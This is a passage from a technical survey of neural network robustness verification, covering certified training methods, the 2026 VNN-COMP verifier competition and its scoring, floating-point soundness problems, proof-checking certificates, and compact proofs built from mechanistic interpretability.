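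A poor loss can lower certified accuracy, but it cannot produce a false proof, because training uses the loss only to choose the weights. A sound verifier then checks the finished network on the whole box around each test image, without using the loss, the attack or α.

The choice of verifier affects how a network should be trained. De Palma and colleagues explain that a less precise verifier calls for a larger α, which lowers ordinary accuracy. The best α also depends on ε. In the MTL-IBP settings that Kaulen and colleagues list among their best for CIFAR-10, α is 0.001 or 0.002 at ε = 2/255 and between about 0.2 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even a weight of 0.001 can matter, because the IBP loss can be very large when the intervals are loose.

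### Learning from robust teachers

Certified networks remain far less accurate than networks trained on attacks. In 2023, De Palma and colleagues noted that a network trained on attacks had withstood them on 57.70% of ImageNet images at ε = 4/255. The highest certified accuracy was 9.54%, on reduced-size images and at the much smaller ε of 1/255. This gap may exist partly because attacks fail to find some counterexamples and verifiers fail to prove robustness for some inputs where it holds.

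Two methods from 2026 are meant to transfer some of the attack-trained networks' accuracy to a "student" network through distillation, in which the student learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher has the same architecture as the student and is trained on attacks first, after which its weights stay fixed.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, combines the CC-IBP loss with a penalty on the student's features, the values that enter its last layer. This method is called CC-Dist. Let t be the teacher's value for a feature on the unaltered image, and s the student's value on the attacked image. IBP bounds the student's value between l and u over the whole box. The penalty is then the larger of

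((1 − α)s + αl − t)² and ((1 − α)s + αu − t)²,

added up over all features. Suppose t = 1, s = 1.2, l = 0 and u = 4. The penalty is 0.04 for α = 0, which compares only the attacked image with the teacher. It is 0.23 for α = 0.1 and 9 for α = 1, which is an upper bound on the squared distance anywhere in the box.

De Palma found that CC-Dist significantly improved the trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. The students had much higher certified robustness than their teachers, so they did not simply inherit the properties that make attack-trained networks hard to verify. The gain required a teacher that was resistant to attacks.

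AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keeps the teacher out of the interval bounds. Its loss, apart from extra regularisation, is

(1 − α)·KL(teacher on x, student on x_adv) + α·L(m_IBP).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the unaltered one. The paper proves that this part of the loss gives the same gradients as training on attacked images with the teacher's probabilities as labels. If the teacher rates an image 80% cat and 20% dog, the student in effect trains on those probabilities instead of the single label "cat". In a common experimental setup, matching class probabilities gave up to 5.40 percentage points more certified accuracy than matching features. The teacher adds only one pass through a network per training step.

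### Accuracy in 2026 and the cost of the proofs

Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe in their report on the 2026 competition. CNN-7 is the standard seven-layer convolutional network, and the wide version has more filters in each layer. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network.

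| Data, ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

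Since CROWN-IBP's 2019 results, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 12 percentage points at ε = 2/255 and by less than 2.5 at ε = 8/255. Some of the increase comes from using a stronger verifier.

The first two rows do not show which network is more robust, because some images remain undecided. The robust share is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one. The wide network may be more robust, but proving it would take a better verifier or more time.

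Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, and these timeouts alone took more than 830 hours of computing. Kaulen proposed the benchmark because he considers verification a major bottleneck. He argues that better training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees within a reasonable budget.

The benchmark has ten problems from each network, chosen by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them. Four had taken less than 100 seconds, three had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and three had timed out. Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark but 5% of all the original checks. The competition also limited each benchmark to six hours, an average of at most six minutes per problem.

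α,β-CROWN did best, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples, and left 22 of the 60 problems unsolved. The runner-up, Vibecheck, found 22 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a baseline that uses bounds without splitting cases, also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs. Fast bounds can still certify many ordinary test images on such networks, but they failed on every provable problem in this deliberately difficult selection.

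### Older methods, tuned again

Each certified training method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy. Researchers have mostly compared one network per method, so a result can depend on which trade-off they chose and how thoroughly they tuned. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which no other network from the same search has higher accuracy of one kind without lower accuracy of the other.

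They gave every method 300 training runs for each dataset and radius. An automated search chose the settings, using fast incomplete verifiers to estimate certified accuracy. α,β-CROWN then checked some of the best networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares some of the CIFAR-10 results with those of *CTBENCH*, the 2024 comparison. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

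| Training | 2/255, *CTBENCH* | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, *CTBENCH* | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

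CROWN-IBP gained the most, nearly nine percentage points of ordinary accuracy and four of certified accuracy at ε = 2/255. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues had introduced a gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss during training. One reason for the gain is that later researchers had dropped this shift. Kaulen and colleagues restored it and found it crucial for both IBP and CROWN-IBP.

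At 8/255, the retuned methods perform similarly, and plain IBP gave the best trade-offs when high ordinary accuracy was the priority. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP certified 94.00% of images, compared with 93.73% for MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. But the newer losses are clearly better at small radii. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, MTL-IBP certified 30.67% of images, while the best IBP network certified less than 22%.

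All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose their settings on the test images themselves. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, the new front was worse for every method, though having fewer images to train on may explain part of the drop.

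### Cheap verification or stronger verifiers

Verification can take longer than training. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, all 300 training runs took about 240 hours, while verifying ten of the resulting networks took about 1,300 hours. Verification averaged 47 seconds per image, compared with 7 seconds for networks trained with IBP. Evaluating a method this way is difficult for groups without large computing clusters, and a system that needed a proof for every new image would have to run the verifier each time.

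Kaulen and colleagues therefore want certified training to aim for networks that can be verified quickly, rather than rely on ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. On CIFAR-10, they found essentially the same best settings with a limit of 100 seconds per image as with 1,000 seconds. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced the total verification time to 208 hours, about a sixth of the time needed with the longer one.

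But 100 seconds still gives a complete verifier time to split cases, and at small radii this can certify many more images. Kaulen and colleagues quote results for the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, where CROWN's bounds certified 51.35% of the images and a complete verifier certified 63.24%. An IBP network from 2021 reached 52.85%, so fast bounds alone would have ranked it above MTL-IBP. When Kaulen's team retrained both networks, attacks failed on 68.76% of the images for MTL-IBP and 57.50% for IBP, which suggests that this ranking would have been wrong.

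Fast bounds can also rank networks trained with the same method in the wrong order. Among the ten MTL-IBP networks that the team verified at 2/255, the rank correlation between certified accuracy from CROWN and from the complete verifier was only 0.33, where 1 means the same order. At 8/255 the correlation was 0.98, and complete verification raised the original MTL-IBP result only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

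A long search changes little at 8/255, so the case for faster, less thorough verification is strong there. At 2/255, skipping the search would mean either losing many valid certificates or training with more weight on the intervals, which lowers ordinary accuracy. A faster complete verifier would reduce the computation without either loss, and Kaulen's own benchmark encourages people to develop one.

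### The effect of the random seed

Small differences between methods can also come from chance. A number called the seed determines a network's random initial weights and the random order of its training images. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. They stopped each run once accuracy reached 99.4%, then gave α,β-CROWN five minutes for each of 100 test images.

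The networks' ordinary accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. But at ε = 0.007, the share of images proved robust averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.966, so the differences were not due to Le and Cao's choice of images. On a dataset of Mars photographs, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points and the correlation between halves was as low as 0.311.

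Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers that reported gains of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness without confidence intervals, and argue that these gains are unconvincing. The comparison is too harsh on certified training. Le and Cao used networks with ordinary training and tested them at radii where the average share of proofs falls steeply, from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. In that range, a small difference between networks can change many results. Because of the five-minute limit, some of the variation may also reflect how hard the networks are to verify rather than how robust they are.

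Certified training appears to be much more consistent. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their training runs with three seeds and found standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points, so they treat only larger differences as significant. The highest certified accuracies they list for IBP (35.35%) and MTL-IBP (35.74%) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 differ by less than that.

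## 2020 to 2026: what the competitions measure

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, so researchers need a fair way to compare verifiers, which papers rarely provide. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, complains that researchers usually test a new method on a few benchmarks, often ones they created for that purpose. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In recent years, the organisers have run all the verifiers themselves on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost.

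The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with a total of 3,373 problems, or instances, each with its own time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. The best tool on each benchmark then receives a score of 100, and the others receive proportional scores, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. Since 2025, tools have earned no extra points for finishing faster within the time limit.

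α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points and solved 3,164 instances.

### What search adds

Kaulen entered a deliberately simple verifier, SuperSimple, as a baseline. It runs a PGD attack, tries CROWN's bounds and then α-CROWN's, and returns "unknown" if these fail. Because it never splits a problem into cases, it gives a rough measure of how much the search contributes. Ladner and colleagues report these results, among others:

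| Benchmark | Instances | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 121 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 180 | 21 | 25 |
| Sheared MNIST digits | 72 | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 161 | 418 |
| Networks for computer systems | 194 | 26 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 | 139 |

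On the 16 benchmarks for which the report lists SuperSimple's results, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,087, so a simple attack is nearly enough to find the violations. The gap was much larger for proofs, where SuperSimple found 544 and α,β-CROWN found 1,607. Splitting may not explain the whole gap, because α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes and had a graphics card, while SuperSimple ran without one.

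Another entry, Agate, used only interval bounds, which are usually much looser than SuperSimple's, but unlike SuperSimple it split the input box. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, Agate found 85 proofs and SuperSimple found 54. On the CORA and malware benchmarks, where the networks have between 784 and about 4,000 inputs, Agate found none. Splitting made up for the looser bounds only on the benchmark with few inputs.

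Search adds little on the CORA benchmark, probably because of how its networks were trained. Six of the nine networks were trained with IBP or a similar method based on zonotopes, both of which make verification easier. The benchmark also allows only 30 seconds per instance, which leaves little time to search. α,β-CROWN left 28 of the 180 instances undecided.

SuperSimple's zero on CIFAR-100 is misleading because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, first removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust. It used a similar filter for TinyImageNet. Fast bounds might have proved many of the original images robust, especially since the CIFAR-100 networks had been trained with CROWN. SuperSimple proved none of the remaining images robust even with α-CROWN's better slopes, though its slower hardware may be part of the reason, since it had 100 seconds per image for networks with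 millions of parameters.

Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster since 2017. That year, Reluplex took 110 hours on proofs for the property about a distant, slow intruder and timed out on four of the 45 networks. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, including the 45 for this property, with a limit of 116 seconds each.

### What a ranking leaves out

A tool with a low total can still solve problems that the winner cannot. König tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images per classifier and default settings. On MNIST networks with ReLUs, at least one of the five verifiers that run on CPUs solved 1,913 of 2,500 instances, but only 42 were solved by all five. A single weak tool could cause that low overlap, but König also measured how much each verifier added to the others and found that the best ones complemented each other.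 Likewise, in the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN had similar results, but each solved many instances that the other could not.

Developers can also see the competition's benchmarks in advance and tune their tools for them, so someone using a tool's default settings may get worse results. Entrants propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 in the main track, and Stanley Bak, who co-developed the runner-up, helped propose three.

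Bak and Doug Wehbe built that runner-up, Vibecheck, in only two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines mostly familiar methods, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming, slope optimisation and branch and bound on a graphics card. It solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and gave no wrong answers.

The competition gives credit for correct answers, even those without proofs. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and searches for the highest and lowest values. If it finds no violation, it can report that the property holds, although its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu it received credit for 115 properties that hold, more than twice as many as SuperSimple, which computes valid bounds. On an image-generation benchmark it received credit for nine, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved eight. It also gave two wrong answers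 on that benchmark, and the penalties reduced its score there to zero.

### How far the methods reach

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties specified for the network, with a limit of 20 minutes for each. These proofs do not show that VGG16 is robust in general, because some of the properties allow a change to only a single pixel and all of them cover only images close to the chosen ones.

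Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In one benchmark, tools check whether a small controller keeps a simulated drone stable. Ladner and colleagues list the controller as having 275 parameters and six inputs, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. The time limit was about 27 seconds per instance, much shorter than for VGG16. Five tools solved every instance for a set of two-input networks with up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero.

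Networks that use other operations can be harder to verify. No tool proved that any property held for the traffic-sign classifiers, whose units output only 1 or −1, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances.

Vision transformers are also difficult to verify because their attention layers multiply computed values together. The benchmark's two transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The properties allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances and Vibecheck proved 111.

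A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. They may be valid, but the benchmark can't test this, because its proposers had removed the images for which they found counterexamples. A program that always answered "proved" would also get a perfect score unless another tool found a counterexample. ACT's results on other benchmarks are a reason for caution. It received penalties on seven of the eight sheared MNIST instances with known violations, and on CIFAR-100 it proved only 35 instances to α,β-CROWN's 127. ACT's 200 proofs also affect the ranking, because they set the standard for a score of 100. α,β-CROWN scored 61.5 on this benchmark, and the shortfall accounts for most of the points it lost in the whole competition.

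### Wrong answers in 2026

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track:

| Tool | Penalties | Where most occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classifiers |
| nnenum | 58 | sentence classifiers |
| SuperSimple | 14 | encoded logic formulas |
| ACT | 10 | sheared MNIST digits |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | encoded logic formulas |
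| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The count includes missing and invalid counterexamples, so not all of these are false proofs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples Agate submitted, even when it had correctly found a violation.

The penalties can outweigh many correct answers. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier instances, but 86 penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86 instances, it would have scored about 89 there and narrowly moved from fourth place to third.

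The organisers can penalise a wrong answer only if someone detects it. If every tool reports that a property holds, they usually cannot tell whether it does. Two benchmarks help by including problems with known answers. One encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas as networks, much as the hardness proofs described earlier do. Half of the formulas have a solution, so half of the properties are false. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 100.

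The other benchmark is a version of SoundnessBench with counterexamples that attacks rarely find. Most verifiers start with an attack, so Zhou and colleagues hid the counterexamples to make sure the tools would go on to construct proofs. SuperSimple's attack found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 instances but lost 150 points on the last one, so Vibecheck, which solved 53, won the benchmark.

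### Rounding errors

Most verifiers model networks using real numbers, but networks usually run on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so a proof can fail to hold for the network as it runs. Suppose the small example network adds 10,000,000 to its margin and then subtracts it again. In real arithmetic the two steps cancel, and the minimum margin is still 0.5. In the common 32-bit format, numbers of that size have no fractional part. The margin at the centre of the square drops from 2.5 to 2, which is still positive, but the margin at (1, 0) drops from 0.5 to 0, and the property fails.

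Verifiers that compute in floating point add rounding errors of their own. Jia and Rinard exploited both kinds of error to find false proofs from MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. Their search had three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the image in the box with the smallest margin, which is barely above zero.
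3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to its pixels until rounding pushes the computed margin below zero.

They did this for several versions of the same network that differed only in how the software computed the convolutions. Each version rounds differently, so each needed its own search. The attack works at the edge of what the verifier can prove and requires specially darkened images.

Incomplete verifiers have pessimistic bounds that leave some room for rounding, which might make them safer. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests this on a certifier that multiplies a network's Lipschitz constant by ε and checks that the margin is larger than the result. The certifier has a machine-checked proof of correctness and computes in exact arithmetic, but it assumes that the network also uses exact arithmetic.

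For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii, a search among images with standard pixel values found none. Murray then altered the networks as in the example above, by adding a large constant in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

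Rounding seems to be a small problem for ordinary networks at the radii people use, but it becomes serious if the supplier of the network wants to deceive the verifier. Murray's own certifier adds a bound on how far rounding can move the outputs, and rejects every certificate that the searches had refuted. It also rejected a few valid certificates because of this bound, and more on CIFAR-10.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test problems, written in C, for tools that do this. The problems range from single activation functions to whole networks, and all have known answers.

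Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the property's conditions by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the allowed set. If the output misses the condition for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't be used to penalise other tools.

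Two tools can therefore still earn points for opposite answers. If the small network's constant is 2.00005, the true minimum margin is 0.00005 and the property holds. A tool that proves the property gets 10 points, and so does one that submits (1, 0) as a counterexample.

### Proofs that another program can check

Marabou uses the method of *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) to produce certificates that a separate program can check. Each certificate records the case splits as a tree and includes, for each leaf, the reason that case contains no counterexample. For the small example, the tree has the same three leaves as the Reluplex proof: h1 off, h1 on with h2 off, and both on. In each case, h1 + h2 is at most 2, while a counterexample would need at least 2.5.

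A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the bound in each case is right. It does not search, and it needs no division, which makes rounding errors less of a problem. If a check fails, the property may still be true, because the verifier may have reached the right answer with a flawed proof.

The verifier must also justify the shortcuts it takes. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how a proof records each shortcut as a lemma. For example, if a ReLU's input can never be above 0, its output must be 0. Each lemma includes the combination of equations that establishes the input bound, so the checker can confirm the lemma too.

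The main drawback is size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. With the search described earlier, ten copies of the small network would need a proof with 59,049 leaves. A counterexample, by contrast, is one input, however large the network. If every true property had a proof that was short in the same sense, the classes NP and coNP would be equal, which would settle a major open problem in computer science.

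Users still have to trust the checker, but it is much simpler than a verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that researchers then need to verify only the checker. Marabou's original checker was part of Marabou. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent one in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving them correct.

Such a checker would have caught a verifier that closed a case without a valid reason. It would not catch Murray's altered networks if it also treated them as functions on the real numbers. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs for properties that hold, but its organisers have made requiring them a long-term goal.

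## Whether a proof of robustness requires understanding the network

Neither Marabou nor the program that checks its certificates contains any description of how a network tells a 3 from an 8. But some researchers think proofs about large networks will have to start from such a description, because a search without one takes too long.

### Weights, structural facts and explanations

Knowing a network can mean knowing its weights, a structural fact about it, or an explanation of what it computes and why. In the small example, the weights are the coefficients in h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and the margin 2.5 − h1 − h2. One structural fact is that both ReLUs are unstable on the full square but stable on the smaller rectangle. An explanation is that h1 + h2 equals x1 plus the larger of |x1| and |x2|, which gives the short proof without splitting into cases.

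All the verifiers described so far work from the weights, and none takes an explanation of the network as input. IBP and CROWN compute ranges directly from the weights. Complete verifiers also rely on structural facts, such as which ReLUs are unstable and which combinations of modes no input can produce, but they derive these from the weights as they run. Because verifiers work on the weights, one network can be much harder for them to verify than another that computes the same function.

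### Training instead of explaining

Certified training suggests that a proof of robustness doesn't require understanding the network. Optimisation changes the network's computation until a simple bound can prove the property, whether or not anyone can describe the resulting computation. In the small example with an adjustable weight w on x2, training lowered w because that raised the interval bound, regardless of what x2 stood for. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) gives the first convergence analysis of IBP training, for wide two-layer networks, also without describing what the trained network computes.

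Some of the best evidence for this view comes from MNIST at ε = 0.1, where Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer architecture in several ways for *CTBENCH*:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| IBP | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |
| TAPS | 99.16% | 98.58% | 98.52% |

As on CIFAR-10, "about 0%" means that MN-BaB proved none of the first ten images robust. The three networks perform almost equally well, but only the two with certified training have proofs of robustness. Ordinary training reached 99.50% accuracy, so TAPS made robustness provable on nearly every image while lowering accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. The loss is much larger on harder data such as CIFAR-10. Certified training may therefore produce networks that solve the task in a different way, or it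 may just leave them able to compute less.

### What differs inside certified networks

Ordinary and IBP-trained networks differ most clearly in their ReLUs. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, found that more than 95% of the units in an ordinary network were unstable. In an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, most were "dead", staying off throughout the box around an image. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) explains why. Intervals lose no precision at a unit that is always off, because its output is exactly zero, but they can lose precision at units that are unstable or always on. IBP training therefore pushes units towards being off.

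CROWN can do worse than IBP on such networks, but Lyu and colleagues also proved that it is always at least as tight as IBP if its lower line for an unstable ReLU stays at zero. On one IBP-trained network, IBP left 70.10% of images unproved. CROWN-IBP left 85.66% unproved with CROWN's usual lines and 70.01% with the lower lines at zero. The improvement over IBP is tiny because both methods treat a dead unit the same way.

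Loose bounds can exaggerate the number of unstable units, but Mao and colleagues also found a difference between training methods by sampling. They ran MNIST networks on 50 random inputs near each image and counted the units that changed mode. Attack training and certified training both gave lower counts than ordinary training. At ε = 0.1, IBP left about a third as many unstable units as EDAC, an advanced form of attack training. The loss varies more smoothly across the box when fewer units change mode. This also makes attacks easier, which may be why a single gradient step is often enough for the attack in a mixed loss.

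Lyu and colleagues argue that so many dead units limit what a network can represent and block the gradients it learns from. To test this, they replaced the ReLU with a unit that has a slight slope below zero and levels off above an adjustable point. This unit can be insensitive to small changes at high values as well as low ones. With IBP training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, ordinary accuracy rose from 60.78% to 65.83% and IBP-certified accuracy from 44.81% to 52.16%. The slight slope alone raised ordinary accuracy to 67.7% and certified accuracy to 47.98%, so part of the gain probably came from better gradients. With CROWN-IBP training, the new unit raised both accuracies by only about 0.3 points.

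However, a large share of inactive units does not prove that a network has lost capacity. A unit that is off for one image can be on for another, and even the ordinary MNIST network in *CTBENCH* had only 43% of its units active on unaltered images. At ε = 0.1, networks trained with TAPS and MTL-IBP had more inactive units than those trained with IBP, but their ordinary and certified accuracy were both higher.

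The networks' behaviour gives indirect evidence about the features they have learned. Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Of the 10,000 test images, 9,180 had a proof for all six networks and 452 had a proof for none. If the networks had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 6,816 and almost zero. Some images therefore seem to be hard for every certified network.

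The same team tested the networks on MNIST images with 15 kinds of corruption that were absent from training. Certified training generally did better than ordinary training, but not when the brightness changed. It did better than training on attacks when the corruption reduced digits to their edges, but worse when the corruption added a stripe. This suggests that certified networks use different features, since a uniform loss of ability would probably not help with some corruptions and hurt with others.

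None of these studies separates a changed mechanism from a loss of capacity. A network that had merely lost the ability to use fine detail might also have fewer unstable units, fail on the same hard images and ignore some corruptions. The MNIST comparison comes closest, because its networks have almost the same accuracy, but MNIST is so easy that a network could lose a lot of capacity without losing much accuracy. A better test would use a task for which researchers can identify the algorithm a network has learned. They could then train networks to equal accuracy, with and without certified training, and compare the algorithms.

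### Proofs built from an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach, leaving the weights unchanged and using an explanation of the network to shorten the proof. The explanation comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights and activity. The proofs give a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas most verifiers establish robustness around one input at a time.

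Their networks are small transformers (the architecture behind language models) with one layer, one attention head and no ReLUs. Each takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 17 million. The team trained 151 of these networks with different random seeds, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

In this explanation, the attention head gives each number a weight that grows exponentially with its size, so 31 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 30. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, and the network outputs the largest one.

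Each proof consists of a theorem and a computation. The theorem establishes that a certain program never overstates a network's accuracy, whatever the network's weights. Running the program on a particular network then gives the bound, and the number of operations measures the length of the proof. The team wrote 102 versions, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy bound | Unexplained dimensions |
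|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The cubic proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For example, in the input 5, 9, 30, 12, the last number has a special role because the network gives its answer at that position. If the network is right whenever the numbers accompanying 30 and 12 are both 5 or both 9, it is also right when one is 5 and the other is 9. The cubic proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

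The sub-cubic proofs treat all numbers well below the maximum as one case and use a worst-case bound for them. This works because the attention head gives such numbers little weight. The proofs must also bound sums whose terms depend on the same quantity, and a step called averaging tightens those bounds. Suppose f is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, while g is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, plus or minus 1 depending on z. The sum f + g is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums gives −1. If the program first adds g's average over z to f and subtracts it from g, the first term is always 10 and the second is at least −1, so the bound is 9.

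Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer "unexplained dimensions", the free numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. They conclude that compact proofs both require and provide understanding. The correlation is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a proof that assumes more structure leaves fewer free numbers and usually fewer cases to check. Most of the reduction in work also required relatively little understanding. The cubic proof cut the work by a factor of about four million, and the sub-cubic proofs cut it by only another factor of 8 to 16. On networks of this size, simplifying the attention scores did not make the proof shorter or tighter.

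Comparing proofs of equal length gives better evidence. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. The 151 networks fit this assumption to varying degrees, and the bounds tended to be tighter for those that fit it more closely. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, how closely the networks fit the assumption accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

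### Errors without structure

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. A network's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and each matrix follows a simple pattern except for a small remainder. Nobody has explained the remainders, so anyone writing a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The bound on their combined error is then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the accuracy bound useless. The team suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

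Intervals are too wide in random networks for much the same reason. Certified training can change the weights, however, while a compact proof applies to fixed weights.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with ReLUs in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). Their networks add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. A layer of 512 ReLUs approximates the area under wave-shaped curves, with each ReLU contributing one rectangle. For the main network, the actual approximation error was between 3% and 5%. A proof based on this explanation, which took time proportional to the number of parameters, could only give upper bounds between 48% and 70%. Errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues did not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

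Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates for the typical case, which would no longer be proofs in the usual sense. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is looking for explanations that would support such estimates. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as combining interpretability with formal verification, using mathematical explanations instead of ones in ordinary language.

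### Proofs as a test of explanations

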